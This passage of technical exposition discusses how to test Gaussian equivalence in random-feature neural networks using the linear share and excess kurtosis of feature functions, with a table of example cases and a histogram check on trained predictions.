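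Splitting the inputs does not correct the kurtosis. Sampling noise is nearly Gaussian, so it can hide a non-Gaussian feature function. In the earlier example with activation z² and g(x) = He_2(x_1), the true excess kurtosis is 12, but with d = 100 and 1,000 inputs the estimate would be around 1. We should therefore increase m until the estimate stops changing. The number of weight vectors, R, also limits the precision. For a Gaussian variable and R = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.05.

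The linear share measures claim (a), and the kurtosis is a partial test of claim (b). Earlier examples show that every combination is possible:

| Linear share | Excess kurtosis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | ReLU, g with a linear part, large d |
| Near 1 | −2 | Weights of ±1/√d, φ_g depends on one coordinate |
| 0 | Near 0 | z², quadratic g spread over many directions |
| 0 | 12 | z², quadratic g along one direction |

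The linear share can be low for reasons other than φ_g curving along some direction. With ReLU and Gaussian initial weights, for example, a g with nonzero mean adds a term proportional to ‖w‖. Rescaling every w to length 1 removes this effect when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. Kurtosis depends only on the second and fourth moments, so a value near zero rules out some distributions but does not prove that φ_g(w) is Gaussian.

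Both numbers apply only to the chosen g and weight distribution. If training continues, g changes and the test has to be repeated. If training has moved the hidden weights far, fresh initial weights provide little information about the network's current neurons.

Even a linear share of 99 per cent does not establish claim (c), because with d² neurons the small nonlinear remainders can add up to a large part of the prediction, and with clustered inputs the predictions can be far from Gaussian. To test the claim directly, one can replace the hidden features with Gaussian variables that have the same covariances, refit the output weights and compare the errors.

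A quicker check is to plot a histogram of the trained network's predictions on new inputs. Wen and colleagues treat a Gaussian shape as a necessary condition for equivalence, although the errors can match without it when both losses are squared. For classification, a separate histogram for each class shows whether a mixture of Gaussians might work where a single Gaussian fails.
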